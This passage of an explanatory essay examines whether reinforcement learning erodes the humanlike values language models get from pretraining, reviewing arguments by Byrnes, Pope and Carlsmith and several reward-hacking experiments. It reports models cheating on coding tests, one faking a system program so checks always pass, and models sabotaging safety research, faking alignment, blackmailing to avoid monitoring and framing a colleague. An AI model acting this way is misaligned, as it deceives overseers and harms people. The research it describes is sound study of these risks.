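Besides protecting earlier learning, the late start of RL means that rewards can act on concepts the model already has. A one-year-old has no concept of honesty for a reward to strengthen, but a pretrained model does, so rewarding one honest answer might affect its behavior in many other situations. In this respect, the human case may lead us to underestimate how far the effects of a reward can spread.

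On the other hand, RL comes too late to influence which text a model learns from in pretraining, whereas innate drives influence a child's experience from birth. This is another reason to expect less from RL than from innate reward in humans.

People also keep receiving innate rewards throughout life, while a model's rewards usually stop when training ends. If someone starts lying to friends, the friends will probably react, perhaps unpleasantly enough to make the person stop. A model gets no such correction after training. Lifelong rewards have more opportunity to shape values, so the human case again makes RL look stronger than it is. But a model's behaviour can change a great deal in a few training steps, so the length of training is a poor guide to its effect.

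Human rewards cover food, pain, play, company and much else, whereas much of the RL on language models rewards only mathematics and code. Most of the other tendencies a model acquires in pretraining should therefore survive this RL, unless narrow rewards turn out to have broad effects.

Natural selection tested innate rewards over many generations, and animals with disastrous ones left few descendants. Engineers have less experience designing rewards. In two well-known failures, one program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, and another went round in circles during a boat race because it earned points for collecting power-ups. A poorly designed reward is no weaker than a good one, but it is less likely to produce good results. The fact that small rewards produce decent people is therefore reassuring only if the rewards are well chosen. Engineers do have an advantage over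 evolution because they can inspect the trained system, change the reward function and train again.

A language model can get more of its behaviour from pretraining than the human case suggests, because a base model writes what it predicts, whereas a child copies other people only if it wants to.

Developers sometimes also penalise a model for departing from its pretrained behaviour, and brains have no known equivalent. The human case therefore overstates the power of RL when the penalty is strong. But the penalty applies to what a model writes, which may reveal little about its aims. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. With a stronger penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the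 problem. They also misbehaved less on other tests, which the researchers suggest may be because the models had memorised the tricks without reasoning about them.

### Ability and aims

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes makes up an example in which a language model has to write a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network would succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 10⁻³, RL from human feedback (RLHF) raises it to 10⁻², and RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises it to 0.3. As in his example of a hard task, each doubling counts as one bit:

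pretraining contributes log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

later training contributes log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

RLHF accounts for about 3 of the 8 bits and RLVR for about 5. Pretraining supplies 95 per cent of the total, and Byrnes puts its share in current models at 99 per cent.

This calculation measures how much each stage contributes to the model's ability to write a proof, not what the model aims at. Suppose pretraining also raises the chance of a fake proof that would fool a checker from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻³. One developer then rewards valid proofs until the model produces them 30 per cent of the time, and another does the same with convincing fakes. Both models get about 156 bits from pretraining and 8 from later training, and the whole difference in what they aim at comes from those 8 bits.

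We also can't conclude that those 8 bits determine all of a model's aims. A model could get much better at proofs without becoming more or less likely to deceive a lonely user. We can't tell from the number of bits whether training on one task will affect behaviour elsewhere.

Byrnes thinks that selecting for success could damage a model's kindness in a way that is hard to see. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that lasts only until betrayal would be advantageous, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. He expects the first to be much more common than the second, because people who write kindly on the internet seldom turn out to be plotting against their readers.

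Suppose lasting kindness starts at 60 per cent, false kindness at 5 per cent, and grumpy or incoherent behaviour at 35 per cent. RLHF removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, leaving about 92 per cent lasting kindness and 8 per cent false kindness. The ratio between them stays at 12 to 1 because human judges can't tell them apart. RLVR then rewards success by any means. If each round of RLVR raises the odds of false kindness by a tenth, the two will be equally common after about 26 rounds, although the model may seem as pleasant as before.

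These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on callous behaviour succeeding more often than kind behaviour. That is plausible when a task has a loophole, but less plausible when a model can pass only by solving the problem. Byrnes accepts that developers can reduce the damage by fixing faulty tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

### What researchers conclude from the human case

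Pope finds human value formation reassuring. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, partly because he thinks people acquire their values through processes much like those developers already use to train AI. Nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, and he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such a single-minded AI either. He also thinks a tendency is easier to train when the data contain many examples of it, and human text contains many examples of people acting on human values.

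Pope argues that people learn to want ice cream by eating it, so developers who don't want an AI to acquire a bad habit should avoid rewarding that habit. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward model will reward. He was also writing before RLVR became a major part of training, and its automatic checks will reward a trick nobody thought of as readily as a real solution.

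Byrnes has a similar picture of the brain but is much less optimistic. Language models can pick up kindness by imitation, but he expects a future AI that learned from reward alone to treat people as a resource to exploit, unless someone works out how to write human social drives into its reward function.

Chen and Macosko also think that current rewards are too simple. Animals have many opposing drives that keep one another in check, and Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align with people's intentions because it lacks such a system. They must mean that rewards have too little variety, not that their specifications are too small, because a reward model can have billions of weights. But variety isn't enough to make a learner considerate, since wolves have many drives too, and wolf puppies still bite the people who raise them. Chen and Macosko also acknowledge that human drives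 go wrong in new surroundings, as when a liking for high-calorie food leads people to overeat processed sugar.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, asked in a December 2025 talk how humanlike an AI's motives need to be for the AI to be safe. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that current methods would give a superintelligent AI strange drives, and that it would use its power to create a world without value to humans. Carlsmith agrees that the drives could well be strange, but objects that they judge AI by whether it could be trusted with unlimited power, and he wouldn't trust a human with that either.

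He would prefer an AI that follows instructions safely. It might refuse an immoral order, but it wouldn't resist correction or being shut down. Such an AI could have odd motives and still behave well where it matters, much as an image-recognition program can work on ordinary new photographs even though someone can trick it into labeling a gorilla as a school bus. Humanlike motives might even make such an AI harder to build, because people object to being shut down or brainwashed.

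If Carlsmith is right, the survival of humanlike values matters less than Pope and Byrnes suppose. He still finds the situation frightening, because an AI that searches hard for unusual plans may find the cases where its idea of honesty differs from ours, and an AI that behaves well only during tests would make the tests useless.

### When a model learns to cheat

Researchers can test directly whether a narrow reward changes a model's general behaviour. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or getting a reward without doing the intended task. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then applied RL in coding environments that came from Anthropic's real training process and were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users,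 sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' goals.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes Anthropic's research as finding three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, applying RLHF with a wide range of safety examples, or using inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

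Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect with very little RL. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions mentioned these tricks. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each.

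They then measured misbehaviour on ten scales. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Runs in which the model had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average, where higher is worse. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated during training but scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

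Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents (200 million tokens) explaining that cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described cheating more favourably, even when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat through RL, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the model trained without the documents.

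Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. Rewarding cheating would therefore also strengthen the related bad behaviour. The documents may have failed because they had to break this link, and they might even have strengthened it.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained the model on documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, two things it hadn't connected before. After RL taught this model to cheat, it gave more answers based on consequences, while an ordinary model trained to cheat did not. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on the documents they had trained on earlier.

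Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broad misbehaviour, however. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with Olmo and GPT-OSS, two families of openly available models. The table shows some of the models that learned to cheat when trained without a penalty for departing from their earlier behaviour. Overall misbehaviour is the average of six tests, including the scenario about framing a colleague.

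| Model | How it learned of the tricks | Overall misbehaviour | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B (two runs) | Documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B (two runs) | Documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

The framing scenario produced most of the misbehaviour in the Olmo models. In the run where its rate was 65 per cent, the other five tests averaged only 2.4 per cent. The change was therefore large in one situation but much less general than in Anthropic's experiment. Jose and Stastny also note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in the Olmo experiments.

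Yudelson and Ivanov found even less change. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wide variety of coding tasks, without documents about cheating and without a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. Both models learned to cheat, including on new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it even replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success. Yet neither model behaved noticeably worse on the six misalignment tests after training.

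The researchers then tried to provoke a broader change in behaviour by telling the cheating model that reward hacking was terrible and evil. They thought the model might come to see itself as bad if it kept cheating anyway. The cheating dropped briefly, then returned, but the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a new character. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. One possible explanation is that documents or instructions about cheating encourage a model to treat it as a single trait that goes with other traits, whereas these models discovered the tricks for themselves. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov accept that longer or better RL might have had a broader effect.

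### When rewards improve general behaviour

A small amount of RL can also make a model behave better in situations it wasn't trained on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's usual kind of RL data. This model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model trained with the same computing power but without these conversations. Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking.

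The improvements were also fairly robust. Prompts that encouraged harmful behaviour had less effect on this model. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, one that had been through this RL kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than one that had received no RL. The experiment did not compare this RL with ordinary RL, which might have given some of the same protection. OpenAI's researchers also built the training data and some of the tests.

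OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which training on text came before RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers used Tice and colleagues' invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. They trained one model on about 340 million tokens of documents showing good behaviour, another on the same amount showing bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three were about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and received no safety training.

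The good examples led to better choices on questions similar to the documents. On more realistic conversations and tasks, though, the models trained on good examples and those trained on bad ones behaved about equally well overall. Scores on the conversation tests improved during RL, except on a test of blackmail. The improvement is evidence against the idea that RLVR always erodes good behaviour.

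This result shows that good behaviour in a questionnaire may not extend to realistic tasks. The 340 million tokens are a very small part of a model's training text, so the result doesn't show that RL can erase what a model learned in pretraining as a whole.

### The three premises

The reassuring argument assumes that pretraining supplies far more information and training than RL does. This is still true of information, and the growth of RLVR may weaken the assumption less than the spending suggests. Byrnes thinks most RLVR compute goes into generating answers and relatively little into changing weights, so more compute doesn't necessarily change the model proportionately.

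The larger source does not always determine a system's values, so the next premise is false as a general law, and it is also unreliable for real training. Jose and Stastny changed a model's behaviour across many situations with 24 steps of RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did so with a small share of the RL data. The smaller source does not always determine them either, since Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat without becoming worse in other respects.

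Pretraining helps determine how far the effects of a reward spread. If a model associates cheating with malice, rewarding it for cheating may make it more malicious as well, but if it treats cheating as just another programming trick, its other behaviour may stay much the same. Pretraining can therefore have a large influence even when it doesn't protect a model's earlier tendencies. It can also affect training through a reward model that has inherited biases from its own pretraining.

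The remaining premise, that pretraining on human text supplies humanlike values, is only partly true. A base model can write as a swindler or as an honest person, so pretraining supplies a range of humanlike characters rather than one set of values. Later training helps determine which of these characters the model adopts.

The argument's conclusion that humanlike values survive RL doesn't follow, even if much of what the model learned from people does survive. If Jose and Stastny's explanation is right, learning to cheat made their model more likely to blackmail people because it had kept the human expectation that someone who cheats is probably bad in other ways too.
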